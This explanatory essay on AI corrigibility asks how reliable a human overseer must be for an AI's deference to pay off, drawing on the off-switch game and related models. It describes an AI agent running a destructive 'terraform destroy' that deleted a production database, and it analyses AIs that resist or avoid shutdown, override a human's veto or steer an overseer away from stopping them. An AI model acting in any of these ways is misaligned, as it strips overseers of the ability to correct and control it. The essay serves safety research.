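# How competent must a human overseer be for an AI's deference to be safe?

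## What deference asks of a human overseer

In AI safety, deference means that an AI system submits an action it intends to take to a human and abides by the answer, including an order to stop. The overseer is the person or group whose decision the system follows. Deference appeals to designers because nobody can write down in advance everything people want from a capable machine, and a person who can halt the machine can limit the damage from whatever the designers left out. But overseers make mistakes too, so every proposal for a deferential AI contains an assumption about the human's competence, which some authors state outright and others leave implicit in the mathematics.

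In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineers, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes software and runs commands. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". As Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, that file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and the agent began rebuilding everything. He noticed an implausibly long list of new resources and stopped the run, but the agent had already created some of them. He then told it to delete the duplicates and leave the rest alone.

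During the cleanup, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, and he did not notice that this replaced the state file for the duplicates with the one for his live course platform. The agent then said it would run the command "terraform destroy", since this "would be cleaner and simpler" than its earlier method. That looked logical to him, and he let it run. The command deleted the automatic backups and the platform's database, which held two and a half years of student submissions. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his account and restored it about 24 hours later.

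Agents usually ask more formally than Grigorev's did. He had switched off its permission prompts, according to his interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so the proposal reached him as a remark in conversation and nothing forced the agent to wait. In the typical case, which Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the agent stops midway through a task to ask for permission to run a command or modify the code, and the developer approves or rejects the request. Users of Claude Code can specify which actions need their permission, as Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. For a long time Claude Code asked by default before running commands or modifying files, a practice that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

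Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these decisions by default on most subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People are therefore making a smaller share of the decisions, but that share includes the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

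An overseer can let a harmful action through (a missed stop) or block a beneficial one (a false stop). Grigorev missed a stop when he let the destroy command through. He arguably made a false stop earlier, when the agent advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's and he refused, to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. Had he agreed, the destroy command could hardly have reached the database.

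The missed-stop rate, m, is the share of harmful actions the overseer lets through, and the false-stop rate, f, is the share of beneficial actions the overseer blocks. An overseer who approves everything has m = 1 and f = 0, while one who refuses everything has m = 0 and f = 1. An overseer's approval rate alone doesn't determine either rate, because someone who approves nearly every request may be careless or may oversee an agent that rarely proposes anything harmful.

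*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the overseer's job as signal detection, in which the person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who steps in on weaker evidence will miss fewer harmful actions but block more good ones. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence or better judgement.

### Utility, expected value and policy

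The arguments about overseers rely on three ideas from decision theory. The first is the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes a person prefers. The numbers need not represent money or selfish interests. The zero point is arbitrary, and here it is the value of doing nothing.

An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A hypothetical cleanup command has a 90% chance of saving its owner ten hours of work and a 10% chance of losing them a hundred. The expected gain, G, is the probability that the action is good times its average benefit if good, or 9 hours. The expected loss, L, is the probability that it is bad times its average harm if bad, or 10 hours. The expected value of running the command without asking is G minus L, or −1 hour, which is slightly worse than doing nothing.

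A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every situation its holder may face. "Ask before every deletion" is part of a policy for an AI. Overseers have policies too. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of a robot that can let a person switch it off. The person's policy is a function that takes the true worth of the robot's proposed action and returns the probability that the person allows it. For a flawless overseer, that probability is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones. For a real overseer, m is the average probability of allowing a harmful action, and f is the average probability of blocking a beneficial one.

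### Reason to defer and acceptable results

To ask whether deference works is to ask both whether the AI has reason to defer, given its goals and other options, and whether the outcome is acceptable to people when it does.

An AI's reason to defer depends on its goals as well as on the human. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that a system that maximizes a fixed utility function will by default resist correction, because it can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing. It will resist even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, and however wise its overseer is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider an AI that tries to serve the human's utility function without knowing exactly what it is. To this AI, the human's decision is evidence about what the human wants, so the quality of the overseer matters. Their example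 of an unfit overseer is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows well enough what it should do and the toddler could not diagnose a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

Acceptability needs a standard that does not refer to the AI's motives. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call an AI's policy beneficial if its expected utility for the human is no lower than a neutral level. They define obedience separately, as shutting down when told to, so an obedient AI may still not be beneficial if its overseer fails to give the order in time.

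The cleanup command shows how the answers can differ. If the overseer approves every good action but also half of the harmful ones, the expected value of asking is 9 minus 5, or 4. That is better than running the command unasked (−1) or doing nothing (0), so an AI that serves the owner has reason to ask. Yet each request still carries a 5% chance of the hundred-hour disaster. Over twenty independent requests of this kind, the chance of at least one disaster is about 64%, which some owners would find intolerable.

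Carey and Everitt would reply that any aversion to risk belongs inside the utility function. If the owner minds the disaster twice as much, it should count as −200, the value of asking falls to −1, and the AI does better to leave the command alone. This reply works if the AI has the right utilities and probabilities and can always do nothing without loss. Under those conditions, an AI that gains by deferring will also produce a result that is acceptable in expectation. But the AI's utilities or probabilities may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which an error in the AI's model of human values removes its incentive to follow a shutdown command. An error in the other direction could lead an AI to defer to someone who misses too much.

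Deference can also be harmless without maximizing the owner's expected utility if the overseer is too cautious. Suppose the chance of disaster is only one in a hundred, so running the command has an expected value of 8.9, but the overseer refuses every request. Deference then does no harm, which meets Carey and Everitt's standard. But an AI that cares only about the owner's expected utility, and knows the overseer always refuses, would do better by running the command without asking.

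### Four meanings of "competent"

People who call an overseer competent may mean any of four things. The simplest is that the overseer makes few mistakes, so m and f are both low.

Another requirement is that the overseer's mistakes do little harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harms, and a count of errors leaves out severity. An overseer who wrongly approves a hundred badly named files may do less damage than one who wrongly approves a single deletion. The usual formal model is the noisily rational overseer, who chooses better options more often than worse ones and makes a mistake less often the worse its consequences would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this overseer as someone who occasionally goes wrong in "unimportant" situations.

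A stricter demand is that the overseer makes no irreversible mistakes, meaning mistakes after which nobody can ever recover the lost value. A mistake can be expensive without being irreversible, such as one that causes a day's outage at a large company. Grigorev's loss looked permanent for several hours, and he writes that for the older courses it would have been. Whether his decision was irreversible depended on a backup copy he did not know existed, which suggests how hard it can be for an overseer to tell, when approving an action, whether a mistake could be undone.

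The remaining meaning of competence is having enough information to judge. Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he says he would never have unpacked that file and then run that command by hand. He had adequate skill but misunderstood the situation. Gaube and colleagues break this requirement into three: the relevant cues have to be available to the overseer, who has to notice them and interpret them correctly.

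Ordinary users of agents often fall short here. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that their understanding of an agent was largely limited to what they could observe directly, such as its outputs and the changes it made. They judged permission requests by rules of thumb, such as how risky the action seemed and whether it fitted the task. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they had expected.

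A good overseer needs more than competence in any of these senses. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an account in which effective oversight also requires causal power, self-control and fitting intentions, alongside access to the relevant knowledge. Grigorev's causal power was slightly limited the first time he stopped the agent, because although he was right to stop it, it had already created some of the resources. Formal theories of deference mostly assume that the stop button works and that the person pressing it means well, and concentrate on the person's judgement.

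### Five views and two disputed facts

Five views compete on how good that judgement has to be.

- Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that the overseer only has to be informative: the AI has reason to wait as long as the person's decisions carry enough information about what the person values, relative to how unsure the AI already is.
- Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, hold that an AI should infer the preferences behind an order and correct for the overseer's mistakes, while erring on the side of obedience.
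- Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, requires an adviser who never makes an irreversible mistake and who may otherwise choose badly most of the time, provided that the best action always has some minimum chance of being the adviser's choice.
- Carey and Everitt, building on Soares and colleagues, hold that the overseer only has to know when to stop the AI, a condition they call vigilance, and they make the AI partly responsible for keeping the overseer in that state.
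- Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and other researchers hold that a weak overseer can judge well with the right help, including help from AI systems.

Much of the disagreement is about two questions of fact. The first is whether people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The noisily rational overseer does so by definition, and Kosoy needs an extreme version of this assumption, in which the adviser may make any mistakes except permanent ones. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but that is only some evidence that they make fewer mistakes on those requests. People also can't take extra care over high stakes they don't recognize. Grigorev caught the surplus resources, a comparatively mild problem, but let through the most destructive command of the night because he believed it would remove only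 duplicates.

The other question is whether the AI's own behaviour can change an overseer's error rates. In the models of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Kosoy, the human's choice depends only on the situation, not on anything the AI does to influence the human. Carey and Everitt drop that assumption. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can steer a conversation so that the user never asks to stop.

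An agent can influence its overseer in this way without anything like intent. Grigorev's agent unpacked the archive, which changed what the destroy command would do, and then gave a plausible reason for running it. Both steps made a missed stop more likely, but testing him on a fixed list of commands would have produced a missed-stop rate that reflected neither.

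## The view that the overseer only has to be informative

The best-known formal argument for deference, the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, leaves out the possibility that an AI can change its overseer's error rates, a case that is hard to analyse. The game can be used to calculate how informative the human's decisions must be for an AI that serves her interests to gain by waiting for them. If the AI is already confident, her decisions may have to be nearly perfect.

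### The off-switch game

The AI has an action in mind whose worth to the human is U. It can take the action at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case she either lets it proceed or switches it off. Shutdown is worth 0, so the payoffs are:

| The AI's move | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
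| Announce and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the AI, which has only a probability distribution over U. The AI's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is an average over the AI's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. If Δ is positive, the AI waits. If Δ is negative, the AI acts at once when E[U] is above 0 and switches itself off when E[U] is below 0.

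In this model, a rational human allows an action exactly when U is at least 0. She blocks every harmful action, so waiting is worth G, the expected gain. Acting at once is worth G − L, the expected gain minus the expected loss. The AI's best alternative to waiting is therefore worth the larger of G − L and 0, and waiting improves on it by the smaller of G and L. That difference is never negative, so an AI facing a rational human never loses by waiting (Theorem 1). It strictly gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative, so even an AI that is very confident the action is good has reason to ask, as long as some doubt remains. For the cleanup command described earlier, where G was 9 hours and L was 10, a perfect overseer would raise the AI's expected payoff from 0 to 9 hours.

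Corollary 1 covers an AI with no doubt at all. If it is certain that U is 5, a human who allows the action 99% of the time makes waiting worth 4.95, and the AI does better to act. If it is certain that U is −5, a 1% chance of a wrong approval is enough to make shutdown better. An AI that is certain of the payoff will therefore defer only to a human who is certain to decide correctly, and even then it gains nothing by deferring. (The paper's formula for this result has its two cases swapped, but the conclusion is right.)

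### Deference and the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information can never lower a rational agent's expected utility. The philosopher Sven Neth sketches the reasoning in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An agent that chooses now gets the expected utility of whichever action looks best now. If it learns something first, it can choose whichever action looks best afterwards. It could always ignore what it learned and act as it would have anyway, so learning doesn't lower its expected utility, and raises it whenever some possible piece of evidence would change the choice.

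In the off-switch game, deference has value because a rational human's decision is evidence about whether U is positive or negative. Suppose instead that the AI is switched off with a fixed probability unrelated to U, whether by lightning or by a person tossing a coin. Waiting is then worth a fixed fraction of E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the AI has no reason to leave itself open to being switched off.

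*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions for Good's theorem. The agent's choice must not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, the agent must stick to its plans as it learns, and its probabilities must be mathematically well behaved. The information must also be free, by which Neth means that learning does not change the agent's options or utilities. Asking a person may break that condition, because a proposal can change what she wants. An AI that tries to satisfy her preferences might then benefit from making them easier to satisfy.

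### The noisily rational overseer

Theorem 1 requires a human who never errs. To relax it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational overseer, whose probability of allowing an action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β is the noise level. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit she approaches a coin toss. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve), Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer:

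Δ = σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × Pr(C)

- μ is the AI's average estimate of U, and |μ| is its size regardless of sign.
- σ² is the variance of the AI's belief, a measure of how unsure it is. Its square root, σ, is the standard deviation.
- dπ/dU is how quickly the human's probability of approval rises as the action gets better, and E[dπ/dU] is its average over the AI's beliefs.
- C is a correction, in which the human reverses the AI's best guess by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction.

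If corrections occurred at random, the AI would expect to lose |μ| × Pr(C) from them. Because they are not random, it also gains σ² × E[dπ/dU].

A rational human's probability of approval jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so with μ = 1 and σ = 1, E[dπ/dU] is the height of the bell curve there, about 0.242. She corrects the AI whenever U is negative, which happens with probability of about 0.159. Δ is the first number minus the second, about 0.083. For a human who decides at random, dπ/dU is 0 and Pr(C) is one half, so Δ is −0.5 and the AI acts without deferring to her.

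Between these extremes, the theorem implies that the AI gains by waiting for a noisily rational human exactly when β is less than σ²/(2|μ|). When β equals that limit, a correction leaves the AI's estimate of U at exactly 0, so the AI is indifferent between obeying the human and ignoring her. With μ = σ = 1 the limit is β = 0.5, and halving σ cuts it to 0.125. If μ is 0, there is no limit, because the AI doesn't lean either way and any information helps. In the example of the toddler in the self-driving car, β is very high and the car has very little doubt about what to do, so it doesn't gain by waiting.

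How demanding this rule is for real people depends on the noise model, and noisy rationality includes the strong assumption that the overseer will almost never approve a catastrophe she could have stopped. At β = 10, she has about a 48% chance of approving an action worth −1, which is barely better than chance. Her chance of approving an action worth −10 is about 27%, and for an action worth −100 it is about 0.005%. This probability falls so fast that the expected damage from a harmful proposal (the harm times the chance that she approves it) never exceeds about 0.28β, or 2.8 in this case, however harmful the proposal is.

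Other researchers do not assume this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained AI systems on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They started from a similar formula but added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters keep making some errors even when one option is far better. A random answer to a two-way question is wrong half the time, so the error rate never falls below 5%, whatever the stakes. A proposal worth −10,000 then carries an expected damage of at least 500.

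*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a principled defence of the noise model, deriving it from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If we know only how well a person does on average, this formula is the one that adds no further assumption about her. (The derivation uses the inverse convention, in which a high β means a rational person.) But we often know more than that. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that a useful model has to vary with the person and the context and change over time. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. Only evidence, not the formula, can show whether costly mistakes really are rarer.

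### How many errors the AI can tolerate

It is possible to state the requirement without a bell curve or a particular noise formula. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, call a human p-rational if she picks the better option with probability p, and they let p differ between good and bad actions. Such a human allows a good action with probability 1 − f and a bad one with probability m, where f and m are the false-stop and missed-stop rates. The AI then compares three expected values:

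- Acting at once is worth G − L.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth (1 − f)G − mL.

Deferring beats acting when (1 − m)L is greater than fG, which means that the overseer prevents more harm than the benefit she blocks. Deferring beats switching off when (1 − f)G is greater than mL, which means that she allows more benefit than harm. If both error rates equal e, the conditions become e < L/(G + L) and e < G/(G + L). The overseer has to satisfy both, so the highest error rate the AI can tolerate is

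e = min(G, L) / (G + L)

This can never exceed one half. It is better to derive the formula than to copy it from Wängberg and colleagues, because their main theorem's statement disagrees with its proof. The statement multiplies the expected loss by the chance that the human judges a bad action rightly. It should be the chance that she judges it wrongly, as in the proof. A corollary is also wrong as printed, because its condition for acting without asking can never hold.

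Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors, illustrates it with Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. There is a 60% chance she would like the hotel, with an average benefit of 30, and a 40% chance she would dislike it, with an average harm of 20. So G is 18 and L is 8. Booking without asking is worth 10, while asking an Alice who never errs is worth 18. The error limit is 8/26, or about 31%.

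Neth adds a version in which Rob is more confident and thinks the booking is worth anywhere from −10 to 90. G is now 40.5 and L is 0.5. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking an infallible Alice is worth only 40.5, so the error limit falls to 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

| Case | G | L | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup command | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Hotel, worth −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
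| Bell curve with μ = σ = 1 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 7% |
| Hotel, worth −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

These limits define "informative" exactly. When the AI is inclined to act, Alice must be more than G/L times as likely to say "no" to a bad hotel as to a good one. That threshold is 2.25 for the unsure Rob, which an attentive person could easily exceed, and 81 for the confident Rob.

Vetoing a good option also matters much more to a confident AI than letting through a bad one. If Alice vetoes one in fifty of the hotels she would like, the confident Rob does better to book without asking, even if she catches every bad one. If she never vetoes a hotel she would like, Rob has reason to ask her even if she lets through 99% of the bad ones. An overseer can therefore be competent enough to give the AI a reason to defer, yet far less competent than anyone would want a safeguard to be.

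The formula also depends on how one measures the error rates. Multiplying L by a single rate m is valid only if the overseer misses large harms as often as small ones, although Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any pattern of irrationality. A noisily rational overseer misses large harms less often. With μ = σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the break-even noise level found above, she lets through about 29% of harmful actions and blocks about 13% of good ones. The AI breaks even by deferring to her because her mistakes cluster on actions that matter little. She lets through only about 18% of the total harm and blocks only about 6% of the total benefit. Putting the unweighted rates into the formula would suggest that she prevents 0.06 of harm and blocks 0.14 of benefit, which would make deferring to her clearly a mistake. To use the formula for any overseer, one has to weight each error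 by its size. Otherwise an overseer will look worse than she is if her mistakes are mostly small, and better than she is if they are rare but large.

In all these calculations, the human knows what the action is worth and errs only in her response. Later models, including a partially observable off-switch game, drop that assumption. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, with the original game as a one-step special case. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, builds on both to study an AI that knows something its overseer doesn't.

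In Tong's example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so that grabbing an item at speed will probably bring down the stack. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the grab looks slightly worthwhile to her, with an expected value of 49. She would approve it if asked, and asking carries a penalty, so the robot doesn't ask. Her judgment is correct given her estimate, but the grab's true expected value is −840. The problem disappears if the two share an understanding that the robot asks only when something is wrong, because the question then serves as a warning.

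### Why the bar rises as the AI learns

Uncertainty gives the AI its reason to ask, but too much makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a designer builds an AI for a customer whose preferences are unknown but who can give a noisy estimate of what an action is worth to her. Programming the AI to treat that estimate as noisier than it is strengthens the incentive to defer. But the AI delivers the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the AI has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

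Even well-founded uncertainty tends to shrink. An AI that learns people's values from their orders, as Milli and colleagues propose, has less to learn from each further order. A LessWrong entry about *updated deference* turns this into an objection to the whole approach. If the AI is unsure what people value, its best plan may be to observe them until it has learned all it can, then act on its conclusions without deferring further. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now so that it can act later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their game, where the human's decision is the only source of information. With other sources, an AI might disable the off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

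Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports that Russell disputed the objection in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell said that the AI in the off-switch game announces its action unless it is already certain what the human will decide. He argued that it could become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating well before it is certain, once it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, and that its best estimate at that point may still be far from what people value.

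The error limit supports part of Yudkowsky's answer. Russell's claim about the game is true if the human never errs, because by Theorem 1 any remaining doubt is then enough for the AI to defer. If the human is fallible, the AI can stop deferring while it still has doubts, as soon as min(G, L)/(G + L) falls below her error rate. The confident Rob still thinks there is a one in ten chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, but a 2% error rate is enough for it to book without her. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether Rob's confidence is justified, which can't be determined from the game or the exchange.

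### Neth's objections

Neth argues that the off-switch game cannot guarantee deference, for two reasons. The first is that an AI may not value information in the way Good's theorem requires. An AI that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead it. An AI that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also prefer not to learn. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* (2023) shows that the problem extends to an AI that maximizes expected utility. If it has any doubt that it will revise its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule, then in some situations rationality requires it to refuse free and relevant information. Some doubt seems reasonable, since exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction.

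A designer could respond by not building AI systems with unusual attitudes to risk. Neth accepts this as reasonable but sees it as a real drawback, because many people are sensitive to risk and may want an AI that acts for them to be so too. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) offers a milder response for agents with imprecise probabilities. It favours decision theories that only permit such agents to avoid free evidence over those that require them to. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since an AI that is permitted to avoid evidence might do so.

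A stronger reply applies if the human's decision takes effect automatically. An infallible Alice then gives Rob the better of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. This is never worse than either booking or doing nothing, so Rob loses nothing by deferring, however risk-averse it is. It also doesn't matter whether Rob would revise its beliefs properly afterwards, because it has no further choice to make. Aversion to information is a problem mainly when the AI hears the human's answer and then makes the final decision itself.

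Automatic decisions do not answer Neth's other objection, that the human's signal may be misleading. Speech recognition might garble Alice's answer. She might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or have strategic reasons to hide it. Neth supposes that her answer is wrong with the same small probability whether or not she would like the hotel, and finds that the confident Rob books without asking once that probability exceeds about 1.2%. This is the error limit derived above, and it shrinks toward zero as Rob's confidence approaches certainty.

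The case also shows that Rob can learn from Alice's answer without deferring to it. Suppose her answer is wrong 2% of the time and she says no. Rob now thinks there is only about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. But it expects a benefit of 45 if she would and a harm of only 5 if she wouldn't, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob would be willing to hear her answer, but would book the hotel even after she said no. Good's theorem still holds here, but it doesn't guarantee that Rob will obey Alice's veto.

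One reply is that Rob is right to book, since an AI shouldn't obey orders that are more likely to hurt a person than to help. Neth accepts this if the AI's initial beliefs about people's preferences are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify those preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about them is presumably just as hard. If Rob's initial beliefs are strange, Rob may see good reason to override Alice where everyone else would see a terrible one.

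Neth worries about rare failures because a single one could be irreversible. The example, from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An AI confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking. But the error limit depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. If Rob is still 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, but the average harm if she wouldn't is 405 instead of 5, then L rises to 40.5, equal to G, and Rob has reason to ask even an overseer who errs nearly half the time. An AI that takes a small chance of disaster seriously will therefore want a second opinion, even from a poor judge. This is reassuring only if the AI recognizes the danger. If Rob believed people would barely mind an orange sky, Rob would put L close to zero and go ahead.

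Neth draws a general dilemma from this: assumptions strong enough to prove that an AI will defer may not be true of real systems, while weaker assumptions are more likely to be true but prove little. The error limit falls in between. If the AI never believes that G and L differ by more than a factor of k, and it believes that the overseer errs less often than 1/(1 + k), weighted by the size of the errors, it has reason to defer every time. For k = 9, that means an error rate below 10%. Training or careful selection might bring an overseer's error rate below such a threshold. The designers would still have to keep the AI's beliefs within the factor of k and make sure that its estimate of the overseer's error rate was accurate, because whether it defers depends on how competent it thinks she is.

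## The view that an AI should correct for the overseer's mistakes

The confident hotel-booking assistant would book the room even after Alice said no, which Neth counts as a failure of deference. Milli and colleagues recommend similar behavior, because people sometimes give orders that work against their own preferences, and a machine that has learned those preferences can serve them better by disobeying. On this view, an overseer doesn't have to be right about each decision, as long as her decisions taken together reveal what she cares about.

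### Inferring preferences from orders

In the model that Milli and colleagues use, a human supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round she orders an action, and the robot sees the order before deciding what to do. An action's worth is a weighted sum of its features. If the action is booking a hotel, the features might be price, distance and quiet. The weights, written θ, are how much the human cares about each feature. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows θ. The robot can see the features but has to work out the weights. Nothing it does in one round affects the next, so it has no reason to experiment.

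A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot estimates θ from all the orders it has received and takes the action that scores best on that estimate, whether or not the human ordered it. Researchers call this way of inferring preferences from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. In this model, obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage is the average extra value it obtains by choosing for itself instead of following orders. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

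Theorem 1 concerns an ideal robot, which acts on the average of its beliefs about θ after taking every order into account. Its advantage is never negative, because it can always follow the order. This holds only if the robot started with the right beliefs about θ and correctly models how the human errs.

According to Theorem 3, the ideal robot obeys blindly if and only if the human is rational. If she always orders the best action, each order rules out every θ under which another action would have been better. Her current order is then best under every remaining θ, and also under their average, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If she sometimes errs, the robot still eventually learns θ, provided it gave the true value some weight at the start. From then on, it can recognize mistaken orders and refuses to follow them.

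In the off-switch game, an uncertain AI could gain by letting the human decide, even if the human's error rate was fairly high. Here the AI's uncertainty gradually disappears, and so does its willingness to follow mistaken orders. In the long run, it follows only optimal orders (Theorem 2).

### Noisy humans leave more to gain but teach more slowly

Milli and colleagues simulated this with 10 actions in each round, 10 features and a noise level β of 2, drawing the weights and features at random from standard normal distributions. By a rough calculation, such a human orders the best of the ten actions only about half the time. The simulated robot used maximum likelihood, a simpler method than the ideal one. This method picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable and ignores prior beliefs. The robot earned more than an obedient robot and approached the largest possible advantage,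 while its obedience fell until it followed the human only when she was right.

Making the human noisier increased the robot's eventual advantage, because there was more for it to correct. But each order then carried less information about θ, so the robot took longer to reach that advantage, and its advantage in the early rounds could be smaller than with a more reliable human. A human who gives random orders leaves the most room for improvement but teaches the robot nothing. So on this view, the overseer's orders must be better than chance, and she must give enough of them before the robot faces a decision that matters.

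Early rounds are therefore the dangerous ones, and a maximum-likelihood robot has an advantage there because it gives the human the benefit of the doubt until it has more evidence. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot that infers preferences from orders would follow a noisily rational human's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot will too (Theorem 4, which needs a generous cap on the size of the weights).

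But an inferring robot never follows an order that no θ can explain. The paper's example has three actions, whose two features have the values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Unless the two feature weights cancel exactly, the first or third action scores higher than the second, so the robot will never obey an order to take the second. If the second action were "do nothing", the robot would never obey an order to stop.

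### Wrong beliefs about noise and about values

A robot that uses maximum likelihood can be wrong about how noisy its overseer is without harm. In the noisy-rationality formula, the probability of an order depends only on the weights θ divided by β. A robot that believes β is twice its true value will therefore estimate weights twice as large, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged (Theorem 5). The ideal robot lacks this guarantee, because it balances the orders against its prior beliefs and uses β to decide how much the orders count. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer maximum likelihood, the cruder method. However, the theorem covers only errors about the amount of noise, so it does not apply if the overseer's mistakes follow some other pattern.

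Missing features do more damage. Suppose the hotel robot tracks price and distance but not street noise. Alice asks for a more expensive hotel further out because it is quiet. The robot assumes she has made a mistake and books a cheap, noisy room instead. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot would have done. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, and it still reached the largest possible advantage in the end. So it is better to give an AI too many ideas about what people might value than too few.

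Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten rounds in the simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each order if it had seen no others. With a good set of features, the answer should nearly always be yes. With too few, many orders look like choices no sensible person could make. If the share of yes answers falls noticeably below 100%, the robot concludes that its model of human values is incomplete and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

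### A faulty AI with a nearly perfect overseer

Carey examines what happens when the AI's own code contains an error. In the simplest scenario, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which, but the AI doesn't. The AI reasonably assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders. There is a 5% chance that the AI is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which gives her an expected loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no strategy of hers can make the AI worth switching on.

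Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects a payoff of at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the command. If the designers hard-code obedience to that one command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any AI that departs from it, and the game becomes worth 0.9 to her. But the AI will take a route where the command is never available if it can, because a slightly unreliable human might otherwise shut it down.

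Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. For example, an AI with the right reward function would treat every order to stop as a mistake if its prior gave the −50 outcome zero probability. A more competent overseer would make no difference in any of these cases, because the AI disregards what she knows.

The fallback test can fail too. Carey imagines an AI that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It watches the human repeatedly choose the good action, predicts her choices perfectly, and passes the test. Once the trial period ends, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will now ignore shutdown permanently. Carey concludes that a stop command should depend on a small, separately verified piece of code, since a designer who got the rest of the system right would hardly need the command.

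### Whether an AI can learn its overseer's error rate

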